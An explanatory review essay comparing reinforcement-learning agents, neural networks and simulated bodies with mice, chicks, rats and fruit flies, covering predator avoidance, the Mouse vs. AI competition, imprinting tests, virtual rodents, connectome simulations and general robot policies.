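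The simulator has the same layout and a predator that follows the same rules. The agent gets one point for reaching the goal and loses one if the predator catches it. It receives the predator's position only when the predator is in view. Han and colleagues used TD-MPC2, a method that learns a world model and plans with it.

The mice reached the goal without being caught in 86 percent of runs and the agent in about 80 percent, but the two behaved very differently. The mice visited 77 percent of the arena and the agent 21.3 percent, and the places they visited overlapped by only 20.9 percent. About 70 percent of the mice's paths kept mostly to the walls, while none of the agent's did. Mice often waited near the entrance when they couldn't see the robot, but the agent set off straight for the goal.

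Han and colleagues also report that agents typically needed several blasts before they began to avoid the predator, whereas a mouse avoided it persistently after one. They conclude that the agents lack an instinct for self-preservation, which is true, but the agents were not built to have one. Under the scoring, a blast exactly cancels a drink, so the agent's haste made sense. If every failed run ended in capture, the agent would have earned an average of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 points in 7.1 steps, and the mice 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 points in 14.0 steps. Per step, the agent earned about 65 percent more. Mice presumably treat capture as much worse than a missed drink, because for their ancestors it usually was. The difference in routes is therefore weak evidence that the agent was less able than the mice. The number of blasts each needed is better evidence, because it concerns learning.

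The researchers also let ChatGPT-4 control the simulated mouse and gave it a picture of the arena and neutral instructions. It entered the arena without any apparent plan, while writing that it was "moving cautiously towards the goal", but it dodged the predator after seeing it. The researchers ran only a few trials because of the cost, and the model is now several generations old.

### Making the agent more cautious

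Han and colleagues then tried to make the agent behave more like a mouse. The agent learns from stored memories of its past moves, and the first change gave the bad memories more weight. In short experiments, the agent learned best when half of each batch of memories came from encounters that had gone badly. The researchers also multiplied the penalties in those memories by 200. With these changes, the agent took more varied paths and kept closer to the walls, but it still didn't wait at the entrance.

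To get it to wait, they changed how the agent values situations. It normally learns to predict Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. The new version aims for this value instead:

target = r + γ [Q(s′, π(s′)) − α Var Q(s′, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and π(s′) is the action it would choose there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. The last term, which is new, penalizes variance in Q across the possible actions, and α sets the size of the penalty. The variance is 0 if every move from a spot is worth 0.5, but 1 if half the moves are worth 1 and the other half −1. The agent will therefore tend to avoid the second spot, even though its best move there is worth more. In practice the variance rose sharply when the predator appeared or came closer.

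An existing method that penalises all surprise did not make the agents wait. The researchers think this is because it also discourages welcome surprises, such as moving from danger to safety.

| | Mice | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Runs with waiting at the start | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per run | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |

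The overlap of 86.1 percent overstates how similarly the mice and the agent behaved, because it counts only whether both had been to a place, not how often or on what kind of path. The modified agent still cut through the middle much more than the mice did. The researchers had also designed both changes after watching mice in this arena, and the result was sensitive to the size of the penalty. They showed that an agent can be made to act like a mouse in one place, but a mouse is also cautious in other places without being tuned for them.

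### Finding a target through fog

In the Mouse vs. AI competition, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, agents had to do a task that mice had already learned (Schneider, Canzano and colleagues, *Mouse vs. AI*, 2025). The mouse runs on a polystyrene ball that floats on air, with its head clamped still and three screens in front of it. As it runs, the ball turns and the scene on the screens moves to match. The scene is a virtual landscape with trees, grass and shifting shadows. A grey object appears somewhere ahead, and the mouse has five seconds to reach it for a tiny drop of water.

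The object starts close by and appears further away as the mouse improves, up to a running distance of 77 centimetres. Fourteen mice took about 13 sessions on average to reach it at least 70 percent of the time from the full distance, wherever it appeared within 30 degrees of straight ahead. Expert mice did 200 to 300 trials in about 20 minutes.

The agents received the same scene as a grey image of 155 by 86 pixels. The winning team say in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) that this resolution approximates a mouse's eyesight, but by the organisers' figures it is about 2.4 times as sharp.

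The organisers tested each agent in the normal scene, in fog, and with three other visual changes that they kept secret. Half the score was the average success rate and half was the success rate in the worst condition, so an agent could not make up for failing completely in one condition by doing well in the others. Competitors could train their agents in fog. According to the competition's online guide, Mouse vs. AI (2025), the mice had trained only in the normal scene before they saw any of the changes.

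Schneider and colleagues measured three expert mice in each condition, but their paper says only that the mice kept "high success rates" where their own basic agents often failed. That was before the competition. Pham and colleagues, a team of students in Ho Chi Minh City, tried a series of networks:

| Network | Average | Worst condition | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 81.0% | 51% | 66.0% |
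| 4 layers | 91.4% | 84% | 87.7% |
| 4 layers, trained on artificially altered pictures | 72.6% | 47% | 59.8% |
| 2 layers | 94.2% | 89% | 91.6% |
| 2 layers with a gate | 95.6% | 88% | 91.8% |
| 2 layers with a gate and normalisation | 96.8% | 94% | 95.4% |

The simplest design performed best. Pham and colleagues think the deep network memorised what the training scenes looked like, which would explain why it did so badly in the worst condition. Adding rain, darkness and odd colours to the training pictures made performance worse, perhaps because the altered pictures looked unlike anything in the real test. Giving the network a memory for earlier pictures didn't help either. The gate, which lets the network suppress unreliable features, made little difference. Normalisation helped most. It rescales each picture using a running average of past brightness, so the network's input changes little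 when a scene gets darker.

The winning agent reached the target at least 94 percent of the time in every condition, compared with "above 70 percent" for expert mice in the normal scene, so it almost certainly beat the mice at this task. But some of the mice's failures may have had little to do with seeing or steering, because they ran for water and performed worse once they had drunk enough. The agent's final score may also be somewhat inflated if the team used scores from the competition's leaderboard to choose between its designs, since the hidden conditions would then have influenced that choice.

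The competition shows that a very small network can learn to steer towards a grey object in poor visibility at least as reliably as a mouse. But the mouse can also find its way home and raise a litter without anyone first designing a new visual system for it.

### Comparing the network with a mouse's brain

The competition also had a prize for the agent whose network most resembled the mice's brains. While the mice ran, the organisers recorded tens of thousands of neurons in the parts of the brain that process vision. They then showed each agent the same video the mice had seen, without further training. From the activity inside the agent's network, they used a simple statistical method to predict each mouse neuron's activity. The score is the average correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

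Pham and colleagues won this too, with a much bigger network of 17.8 million adjustable weights, but their score was a correlation of only 0.152. This means the network accounted for very roughly 2 percent of the variation (the correlation squared). No model could have scored close to 1, because neurons are noisy and also respond to things other than the picture, such as the mouse's running speed.

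The small network that steered best, with 1.4 million weights, scored 0.145. Pham and colleagues conclude from the difference of 0.007 that a network needs a lot of capacity to resemble a mouse's visual system, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that. They also say that about 200,000 training steps gave the best results, though their top score came from the version they had trained longest, for 1.14 million steps. The scores do suggest that doing a mouse's task well and working like a mouse's brain are largely separate, since a network can reach the target 97 percent of the time while predicting very little of what the mouse's neurons do.

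### Chicks that have seen only one object

The mice in these experiments had grown up using their eyes, so they and the agents started with very different experience. Chicks allow a stricter comparison. They can walk and feed themselves from their first day, so researchers can hatch them in the dark and control everything they see. They also *imprint*, becoming attached to the first prominent object they see and trying to stay near it. Where a chick stands therefore shows which object it takes to be familiar.

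*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) used data from 35 chicks, each raised alone in a chamber with a screen at either end. For five days, each chick saw only one object, a virtual one that turned slowly in front of a single background. Then one screen showed that object and the other showed a new one, on various backgrounds and from various angles. Each chick's score was the share of time it spent with the familiar object, so chance was 50 percent.

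The most informative trials put the familiar object on a new background and the new object on the familiar background. The chicks preferred the familiar object well above chance, regardless of the backgrounds. A chick that had only got used to the whole picture would have shown no clear preference.

The artificial chicks lived in a virtual copy of the chamber. Each had a simple body with a camera in its head, and could move forwards and backwards, turn, and look up and down. Its reward at each step was the share of its view that the object filled. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The researchers then froze the network to match real chicks, which stop learning about their imprinted object after the first few days.

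Nearly all the agents learned to approach the object, but none learned to recognise it on a new background. They treated the object and its background as one thing. Garimella and colleagues tried larger networks, a memory for recent pictures, a camera that responded only to changes in brightness, and ten times as much training, but none of these changes helped. Powerful pretrained vision networks, including Segment Anything, which is built to outline the objects in a picture, did not help either. Parts of those networks did separate the object from the background, but the agents never learned to rely on those parts.

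The agents had no clear reason to prefer the object to its background. The two always appeared together during training, so an agent that headed for the background earned just as much reward as one that headed for the object. The chicks' experience was equally ambiguous, so they must have had some prior tendency that led them to the object. Garimella and colleagues suspect that chicks group together whatever moves together, since the object turned while the background stayed still. The motion-sensitive camera was an attempt to give the agents the same tendency, but it picks out a moving object only while the viewer stands still, because the whole scene shifts when the viewer walks. The agents' failure therefore shows that these learning methods lacked a useful assumption that chicks have, but not that they were worse at learning in general.

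### When the networks did match the chicks

Machines have done better at a related test, in which the background stays plain and the viewing angle changes. Live chicks spent a week with one object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees, then had to tell it from another object, seen from the familiar angles or from 11 new ranges of angles. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) report in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* that the chicks scored 79 percent on familiar views and 69 percent on new ones. But artificial chicks that moved around a virtual chamber did poorly on this test too. Pak and Lee (2023) found in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* that most of them recognised the object only from views like those they had seen in training.

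Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested networks that did not control any movement. They moved a camera around the virtual chamber, recorded up to 80,000 pictures, and trained the networks on them without labels. Then they froze each network and used labelled examples to train a simple classifier to tell the two objects apart from the network's activity. The examples covered 11 ranges of angles, and they tested the classifier on a twelfth. Five types of network scored between 68.5 and 82.6 percent, and a smaller version of the best one scored 88.9 percent, matching or beating the chicks.

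But the classifier was trained on labelled pictures of both objects from almost every side, whereas each chick saw one object from one side and got no labels. An untrained network with 34 layers still scored 76 percent, more than the chicks scored on new views. Much of the performance must therefore come from the classifier and from how engineers arranged the layers.

Pandey and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. First, they trained a network with only four layers, which scored 52.5 percent before training and 77.2 percent afterwards, so in that case learning made most of the difference. Second, they ran a test without labels. They trained each network to redraw pictures of the familiar object, then measured its errors in redrawing that object and an unfamiliar one. In four of the five networks, the errors were smaller for the familiar object, as expected if the network recognised it.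 This is their fairest comparison with the chicks, though it gives no percentage to compare with the chicks' 69 percent. Most of the networks that learned from the order of the pictures in time also did well and badly on the same angles as the chicks.

The networks also didn't need more visual experience than the chicks. Pandey and colleagues assume that an animal takes in about ten pictures a second and sleeps half the time, so the networks' 80,000 pictures amount to roughly four hours of a chick's life, while the chicks had a week.

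It seems that a network given a chick's experience can learn to see an object about as well as a chick can, but that learning what to do with what it sees is harder. Samantha Wood (2026), one of the chick researchers, told a conference in March that perceptual and cognitive abilities can emerge when general-purpose networks have bodies designed for the animal's way of life. If so, the artificial chicks may have fallen short partly because of their bodies.

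### Ten rewards or a million steps

Mice can learn quickly. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) released mice into a maze of repeatedly forking corridors, with water at one of 64 dead ends. After about ten rewards, the mice were making what the researchers call correct ten-bit choices, equivalent to picking one option out of 2^10, or about a thousand. Many mice improved suddenly, from one minute to the next.

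Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that mice in the labyrinth learned about one bit per reward. In the usual laboratory test of a mouse's decisions, which offers two options and so a choice of one bit, mice learn about one bit per thousand rewards. A mouse's sample efficiency therefore depends on the task, and is much higher for finding its way through tunnels than for learning which of two signals a scientist has chosen.

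Reinforcement learning agents usually need far more practice than ten rewards:

| Learner | Task | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Find water in a labyrinth | About 10 rewards |
| Mouse | Run to a grey object on a screen | About 13 sessions |
| Winning agent | The same | Up to 1.75 million steps |
| Chick | Recognise an object on new backgrounds | 5 days of seeing it |
| Artificial chick | The same | 1 million steps, or 10 million, without success |

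Counting only rewards makes the gap between mice and artificial agents look larger than it is. The mice that received ten rewards also learned from decisions that led nowhere, and a mouse in the labyrinth makes about 2,000 decisions an hour. In Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, naive mice solved a complex route through a three-dimensional labyrinth within a few rewards. The researchers' computer models suggest that much of the learning happened before the first reward, while the mice were still learning the layout. Tolman and Honzik found similar learning before reward in rats in 1930.

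Converting steps into hours also narrows the gap. If each step of the winning agent in the mouse competition represented a tenth of a second, its 1.75 million steps would come to about 49 hours, compared with a little over four hours for a mouse's thirteen 20-minute sessions. On that assumption, the agent needed about eleven times as much practice as a mouse, rather than thousands of times as much, and it had to learn to see from nothing. Its training took only six to eight hours because a simulator can run faster than real life.

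The same calculation makes the artificial chicks look worse. At ten steps a second, ten million steps take about 278 hours, whereas a chick that slept half the time would have been awake for about 60 of its first 120 hours. The agents trained longest had seen the object for longer than the chicks had, but still could not recognise it on a new background. More experience of the same kind would probably not have helped.

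Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice that had no neocortex or hippocampus, the regions that most theories hold responsible for this kind of learning. These mice explored less efficiently and so took longer to learn the route, but they did learn it, coped with similar problems and remembered the task for weeks. This counts against the view that an artificial mouse must begin with an imitation of the neocortex.

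### Should evolution count as training?

Defenders of AI reply that although a mouse may need only one air blast to learn, millions of years of evolution prepared it to learn that quickly. Han and colleagues accept this, and call the difference in learning speed "natural" because their networks began from scratch.

There is good evidence that animals owe much of their ability to inheritance. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice learned the shortest way to a shelter by exploring a new arena before any threat appeared. When threatened, they tended to take that route without first having to test each one. The mice had learned the layout, but they apparently inherited the rule for using it. An agent that has to learn both the layout and the rule will take much longer.

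Before an animal is born or hatches, waves of activity sweep across its retina even though there is nothing to see. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained small transformers on up to 160,000 simulated pictures of such waves, with settings based on chicks. The early layers became sensitive to edges, and the later layers began to group objects by shape rather than colour, much as newborn visual systems do. The researchers take this to mean that genes need not specify the structure of a visual system in detail. But a chick's genes build the retina that produces the waves, so the waves could be seen as a training set that the chick inherits. Most of the artificial chicks that failed on new backgrounds had started with random connections, so they lacked the prenatal training that a real chick gets.

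Evolution differs from a very long training run, though, because an animal inherits only what fits into its genes, not its ancestors' experiences. A mouse's genome has about 2.7 billion letters. At two bits each, that is less than 0.7 gigabytes, much of it unrelated to the brain, whereas a language model may learn from many terabytes of text. Mice also did not evolve running on floating balls towards grey objects on screens, so evolution must have supplied something fairly general, such as a fear of things that chase them and a habit of exploring before they have any reason to.

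A comparison that counts evolution as part of the mouse's prior experience should also count what the machine started with. When a language model works out a new game in fewer moves than a person, it has already been trained on much of what people have written. The winning network in the mouse competition had an arrangement of layers that engineers had refined over decades, and the team tried several others first. Prior experience helps only if the learner can use it, as the artificial chicks with ready-trained vision showed.

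Whether an unequal start matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Testing whether a learning method is as good as a brain's requires giving both the same start, as the chick experiments tried to do. The same problem arises in comparisons with honeybees, which learn a colour in three visits. For general competence, it doesn't matter where an ability came from. A machine trained for a thousand years in simulation would be as competent as a rat if it could then do what a rat does, including learning the layout of an unfamiliar cellar in one night. Most of the agents in these experiments had trained only in the setting where they were compared with the animals, so they had little chance to learn anything else.

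## Has any simulated animal passed for a real one?

No simulated animal has passed for a real one, and most were never meant to. The agents that researchers compared with mice and chicks each learned one task in one arena. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much harder test, the *embodied Turing test*, in which an artificial animal must be able to do what the living one does.

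In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a judge holds a typed conversation with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The embodied version tests the behavior of a robot or a simulated body instead of conversation. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The paper has 27 authors, including LeCun, and in 2023 they thought that no AI system was close to passing.

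The paper gives two different standards. In one place the artificial animal has to match the skill of the living one, and in another its behaviour has to be indistinguishable from the living animal's. A mechanical squirrel that never missed a branch would meet the first standard but fail the second, because real squirrels sometimes fall. The first is the better standard for general competence. The paper doesn't set a passing score for either. Turing had about five minutes of questioning in mind, but Zador and colleagues don't say how long an observer should watch the artificial animal.

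They single out three abilities that animals share. Animals move around and handle things with a purpose. They behave flexibly, using general knowledge to deal with new situations, whereas a self-driving car might brake for an empty plastic bag. They also use little energy. Training GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for about 5,700 years. But a judge watching a beaver can't see how much energy it uses, so efficiency is more a goal for engineers than part of the test.

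Zador and colleagues suggest working up through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates. An artificial animal would first have to approach food and avoid threats, then combine its senses, return to remembered places and weigh rewards against dangers. Researchers would compare its behaviour with recordings of much of what the real species does. Each research group could also adapt the test to its interests, such as motor control, lifelong memory or social behaviour. That is practical, but a group that tests only movement won't learn whether its animal matches the real one in other ways.

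### Would the rest be easy?

Zador and colleagues argue that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching the perception and movement of animals, and that the remaining step to human intelligence would be "considerably smaller". Their reasoning is close to Moravec's explanation of his paradox, which appeals to evolutionary time. They add that the circuits for sensing and moving are already flexible and can generalise from few observations. They also quote Moravec's view that abstract thought works only because much older knowledge of sensing and moving supports it.

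AI's progress since 2023 counts against that last claim. AI systems have proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians, and they work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people do, all without anyone first building an artificial mouse. If abstract thought depended on having an animal's skills, this should not have been possible.

Defenders of the argument could reply that language models do have this support indirectly, because people with bodies wrote the text the models learned from, and that text often describes things like cups falling and doors sticking. This may well be true, but it would mean that engineers can get the support from text and don't need to build the mouse first.

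Evolutionary time was also a doubtful measure of difficulty. Many species have long had superb control of their bodies, but only humans write proofs. Mathematical ability may have taken so long to evolve because the step was hard, or just because animals had little use for it.

An artificial mouse could still be close to human intelligence, if only because engineers could connect it to a language model. That the argument fails also doesn't mean the test is bad. Proving theorems is little evidence that a machine could build a nest, forage for berries or care for its young, which are the paper's examples of what no machine could do.

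### Should its brain match too?

Two machines can behave in the same way for completely different reasons, so *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter test. A model must behave like the animal, and its internal activity must be as similar to an animal's as one animal's is to another's.

To run the test, researchers record brain activity from several animals in the same conditions and put the model through those conditions too. They choose a measure of distance, M, between two patterns of activity, and collect two sets of distances:

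Between animals: M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

Between the model and each animal: M(Xₘ, Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ and Xⱼ are recordings from two different animals, and Xₘ is the model's activity. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

A model's score for predicting an animal's neurons is easier to interpret alongside how well another animal's neurons predict them. The low scores for mouse neurons in the Mouse vs. AI competition, for example, are hard to judge without that comparison. Feather and colleagues report that models of the mouse's visual cortex reach nearly 90 percent of the agreement between mice, and that models of a region involved in navigation come close to the agreement between animals in both mice and rats. Models of part of the monkey's frontal cortex do far worse, and no model of a whole brain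 meets this standard.

The test is too easy to pass when there are few animals. With three animals, there are only three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal, if the measure is the same in both directions. Even if all three of the model's distances were larger than the other three, a standard rank test would give a probability of 2 in 20, or 0.1, and researchers usually require less than 0.05 before they call a difference real. Any model would therefore pass the statistical part of the test. The other part, which requires that the model's distances not be systematically larger, has no fixed threshold.

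The stricter test also demands too much for a claim about competence. A machine that could live a rat's life by an entirely different method would be as competent as a rat. Feather and colleagues' test is for scientists who want a model of the animal's brain, and they count even superhuman ability against a model because it reveals that the model is a machine.

A simulated animal can resemble a real one in its movements, its brain activity or its choices. News reports and company announcements often treat resemblance in one of these as resemblance in all three.

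### A virtual rat that copies real ones

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues trained the first well-known virtual rat on four tasks, without giving it real movements to copy. It could do the tasks, but it often moved in ways that no rat does. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues therefore trained a virtual rat to imitate the movements of real rats.

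Researchers filmed real rats in a circular arena with six cameras, tracked 23 points on each animal's body, and fitted a simulated skeleton to the points. For training, they picked 847 five-second clips, about 70 minutes of footage, that covered the rats' range of behavior. A neural network controlled the skeleton by applying forces at 38 joints, 50 times a second. It received the current state of the simulated body and the real rat's movements over the next fraction of a second, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to match those movements.

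The network thus learned *inverse dynamics*, which means working out the forces needed to move a body from its present position to a desired one. A person's brain seems to do something similar when the person reaches for a cup of coffee (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The virtual rat could walk, rear, groom and scratch, and it could imitate recordings it had not trained on. Small errors in its position added up, so the researchers reset it whenever it strayed too far from the real rat's position.

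They also recorded neurons in the real rats' motor cortex and part of the striatum, two brain regions that help control movement. Activity inside the artificial network predicted these neurons' activity better than any direct measurement of the rats' movements, such as joint angles or forces. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Author Correction* that a software bug had wrongly excluded many neurons. Fixing it raised the total from 2,092 to 3,831 and left the conclusions unchanged. The neurons came from only three rats per region, too few for the NeuroAI Turing Test to mean much.

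The virtual rat reproduces a real rat's movements very well and its brain activity to some extent, but it makes no choices. If the real rat went to the wall and sniffed, the virtual rat copied those movements, though it had nothing to smell and no reason to go there.

### Moving without a recording

*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes a successor called SCAMPER, which can move without a real rat's movements to follow. It also began by imitating recordings, though only an hour of them. The researchers then trained a second network to represent each small piece of movement as a short code, *z*, and to turn that code back into forces at the joints.

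Two more networks suggest codes based on the body's present state. The *motion prior* tends to continue whatever the rat is doing. The *behaviour prior* also suggests the kinds of change that real rats make, such as stopping a walk to rear up. For each new task, the researchers train another network with rewards. At every moment, it chooses between pursuing a goal and exploring:

Pursue a goal: z = μₘ + δ

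Explore: z = μᵦ + random noise

Here μₘ and μᵦ are the codes from the motion prior and the behaviour prior, and δ is a correction the network learned for the task.

SCAMPER walked, trotted and galloped when the researchers rewarded it for moving at set speeds, even though the recordings contained no trotting or galloping. They compared it with real rats on 18 measures of gait. On average, its walk differed from the rats' by 0.59 standard deviations, its trot by 1.19 and its gallop by 1.91. The walk might pass for a rat's, but the gallop is less convincing.

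SCAMPER also learned to collect treats in a round arena. Each treat gave off a simulated scent, and the program received the direction in which the scent grew stronger. Simpler systems also found treats close to the starting point, but only the version with both priors did well when the treats were far away, because it could wander until it picked up a useful scent.

This involves a much simpler choice than a foraging rat makes. SCAMPER explores by moving randomly, and its networks respond only to the present moment and the last action, so it can't remember which parts of the arena it has already searched. Unlike Tolman and Honzik's rats, it would find its way no better on the tenth day than on the first. Its developers describe it as effectively "blind and deaf", and it doesn't get hungry or full. It needed a separately trained network even for each running speed.

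It also has motors at its joints instead of muscles. Researchers are adding muscles to simulated rodents, often starting with a single limb. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review, describes a mouse's foreleg with 50 simulated muscles, and *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) applies imitation learning to a similar foreleg. *Mus siliconus* (2026) combines a model of the mouse's nervous system with muscles and a sense of touch.

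### A fly trained on 43 seconds of flight

The most detailed simulated insect is a fruit fly. Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, built its body from microscope images of real flies. It has 67 rigid parts, feet that can stick to surfaces, and wings that push against simulated air. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) compares it with NeuroMechFly, another simulated body, which at first could only walk and groom.

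The researchers trained a network to fly the simulated body by rewarding it for following the paths of real flies in 216 recorded flights, about 43 seconds in total. The network started with a wing beat taken from a real hovering fly and learned to make small adjustments to it, which is how real flies steer. On 56 flights that it had not trained on, it was typically a quarter of a millimetre off course. Its wing movements were similar to those of the real flies, although the researchers had not rewarded it for copying them. However, real flies varied the speed of their wing beats much more. The recordings also came from a larger species than the simulated one.

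A second network learned to walk from about an hour of recordings, this time copying the leg movements as well. Like a real fly, it always kept at least three feet on the ground. Vaxenburg and colleagues then gave the flying fly simple eyes of 32 by 32 pixels each and trained another network to steer by sight. It learned to keep a steady height over bumpy ground and to fly along a winding trench without hitting the walls. The terrain was different every time, so the fly could cope with trenches it had not seen before.

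The researchers set the simulated fly's speed and height. A real fly chooses these itself, and also decides when to land and look for food. The simulated fly couldn't land, because one network controlled flight with the legs locked in place and another controlled walking with the wings folded. Like the virtual rat, it reproduced movement. Neither network was a copy of a fly's brain or contained anything like hunger.

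### From a wiring diagram to a brain

Other researchers start with the brain. A *connectome* is a wiring diagram that lists an animal's neurons and the connections between them. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, into a working simulation. They used a very simple model of a neuron:

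τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

The neuron's voltage, v, rises with input from other neurons, g, and otherwise drifts back towards its resting level, v₀, at a speed set by τ. The resting level is −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires and resets at −45 millivolts. Each time a neuron fires, it changes the input of every neuron it connects to by a fixed amount per synapse, positive or negative depending on the chemical it releases. With 0.275 millivolts per synapse and the model's usual time constants, signals have to arrive through about 160 synapses at nearly the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

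Shiu's team built a model of the fruit fly brain by copying the connections from the connectome, with no training. Surprisingly for such a crude model, it predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which drive feeding. It reproduces some brain activity, but it has no body.

In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to the NeuroMechFly body and announced the result as a brain upload. In the announcement, which Human Progress also published as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon credits Shiu's model with predicting "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". But Shiu's team studied circuits for feeding and grooming, so the figure can't apply to most of what a fly does. The connectome also covered only the brain, but the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, handles much of the control of a fly's legs. Muñoz Arias (2026) writes in *The cyborg fly* that Eon's model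 influenced the body through a few neurons the company had picked by hand.

### What the wiring can do by itself

Muñoz Arias used two newer connectomes that include the nerve cord, one from a female fly and one from a male, each with about 160,000 neurons. When either was connected to a simulated body, the body extended its proboscis (feeding tube) in response to sugar on its mouthparts, and its leg joints resisted a push. In the male, an object that seemed to be approaching activated the neurons that normally trigger an escape. The feeding response disappeared when Muñoz Arias shuffled the connections across the whole nervous system, so it depended on the real wiring.

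But the simulated flies couldn't stand up. Their six legs never coordinated well enough to walk, and in free flight they tipped over within a quarter of a second. Sugar under the feet makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it never had that effect on the simulated ones. They stayed in the air only with the help of the flight network that Vaxenburg's team had trained. The connectome could then steer by sending commands to that network.

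Engineered parts like this can make a wiring diagram, or connectome, seem to contribute more to behaviour than it does. A team led by Minnick reported that a simulated fly with the female connectome found food by smell, while flies with shuffled connections could not. A rule the researchers wrote slowed the legs on the side where the smell was stronger, which turned the fly towards the food. The connectome supplied a single number for how attractive the smell was, which set how strongly the fly turned.

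Muñoz Arias rebuilt the simulation and then tried fixing that number at 1. The table shows how many of 32 food sources the fly reached on average:

| Network | Number from the connectome | Number fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real connections | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled connections | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Neurons for learning about smells removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With the number fixed, the fly did about as well with a scrambled or damaged brain as with an intact one. With the steering rule switched off, the intact fly reached only 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk. The steering rule therefore seems to have guided the fly, although the rebuilt simulation was not identical to the original, in which the fly did somewhat better and reached about 30 sources.

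In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) made the same point by connecting the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to the body of a simulated fly. They then trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically. A worm has no legs, so the realistic walking can't show that the brain model was right. The same caution applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds a fly's connectome into a controller and then trains it.

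After the male fly connectome came out, people posted videos of simulated fly brains playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the simulations with available code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one song and couldn't play others.

### Hunger, memory and choice

A connectome also leaves out much of what makes an animal's behaviour change. Chemicals such as dopamine alter how strongly neurons respond, which helps make a starved fly react to sugar differently from one that has just eaten. Connections also change as the animal learns. Muñoz Arias's model includes neither process, so its flies can't get hungry or learn that a smell predicts food.

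Choices are also harder to compare than movements, because rats gallop in much the same way but may take different turns in the same maze for equally good reasons. A fair comparison would need many decisions by many animals in a place that was new to them. Such records exist, for example from Rosenberg and colleagues' mice in a labyrinth. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* moved toward such a comparison by putting a virtual rat in mazes with moving goals, detours and shortcuts. But nobody seems to have tested whether a simulated mouse with a realistic body, placed in a copy of Rosenberg's labyrinth, would explore and learn as the real mice did.

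## How well do robots cope in places they have never seen?

Robot vacuum cleaners have probably worked in more unfamiliar homes than all other robots combined. A good one maps the floor on its first run, avoids the stairs and returns to its charger when the battery runs low, although it may get stuck on a cable. But it only has to deal with floors, while a rat in the same home would also climb the shelves, gnaw through a bag of rice and carry some back to the nest. Since about 2023, several laboratories have tried to make robots that can do more kinds of task. They train one network on many household tasks, then put the robot in a home that was not in the training data.

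### From camera pictures to movements

A *general robot policy* is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its developers usually start with a language model that accepts images, because its training already covers what a plate looks like and that dirty plates go in the sink. They then train it on recordings of robots, mostly steered by people, until it can predict how a person would move the robot next.

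A well-documented example is π0.5, from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, which many other teams have built on. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe how it controls a robot on wheels with two arms, two simple grippers and four cameras. When someone tells the robot to clean the bedroom, the network first writes a smaller instruction for itself, such as "pick up the pillow". It then works out the next second of movement, as 50 successive targets for the arms, grippers, body and wheels. In symbols:

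π(a, s | o, g) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, g)

Here o is what the robot observes, g is the goal, s is the smaller step and a is the movement. The movement depends on the goal only through the step, so the robot can pick up a pillow the same way whether it is making the bed or clearing the floor.

Movements have a complication that single words don't. If half the people in the recordings steered round a chair on the left and half on the right, the average of their routes runs into the chair. π0.5 avoids this with *flow matching*. During training, the developers mix each recorded movement, a, with random noise, ω:

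x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The share τ varies between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference between a and ω from the mixture. To move the robot, the network starts from pure noise and corrects it in ten steps. If the noise put a joint at −10 degrees and the correct angle were 30 degrees, each step would ideally add 4 degrees. Different noise can lead to different routes, but each should pass the chair on one side or the other.

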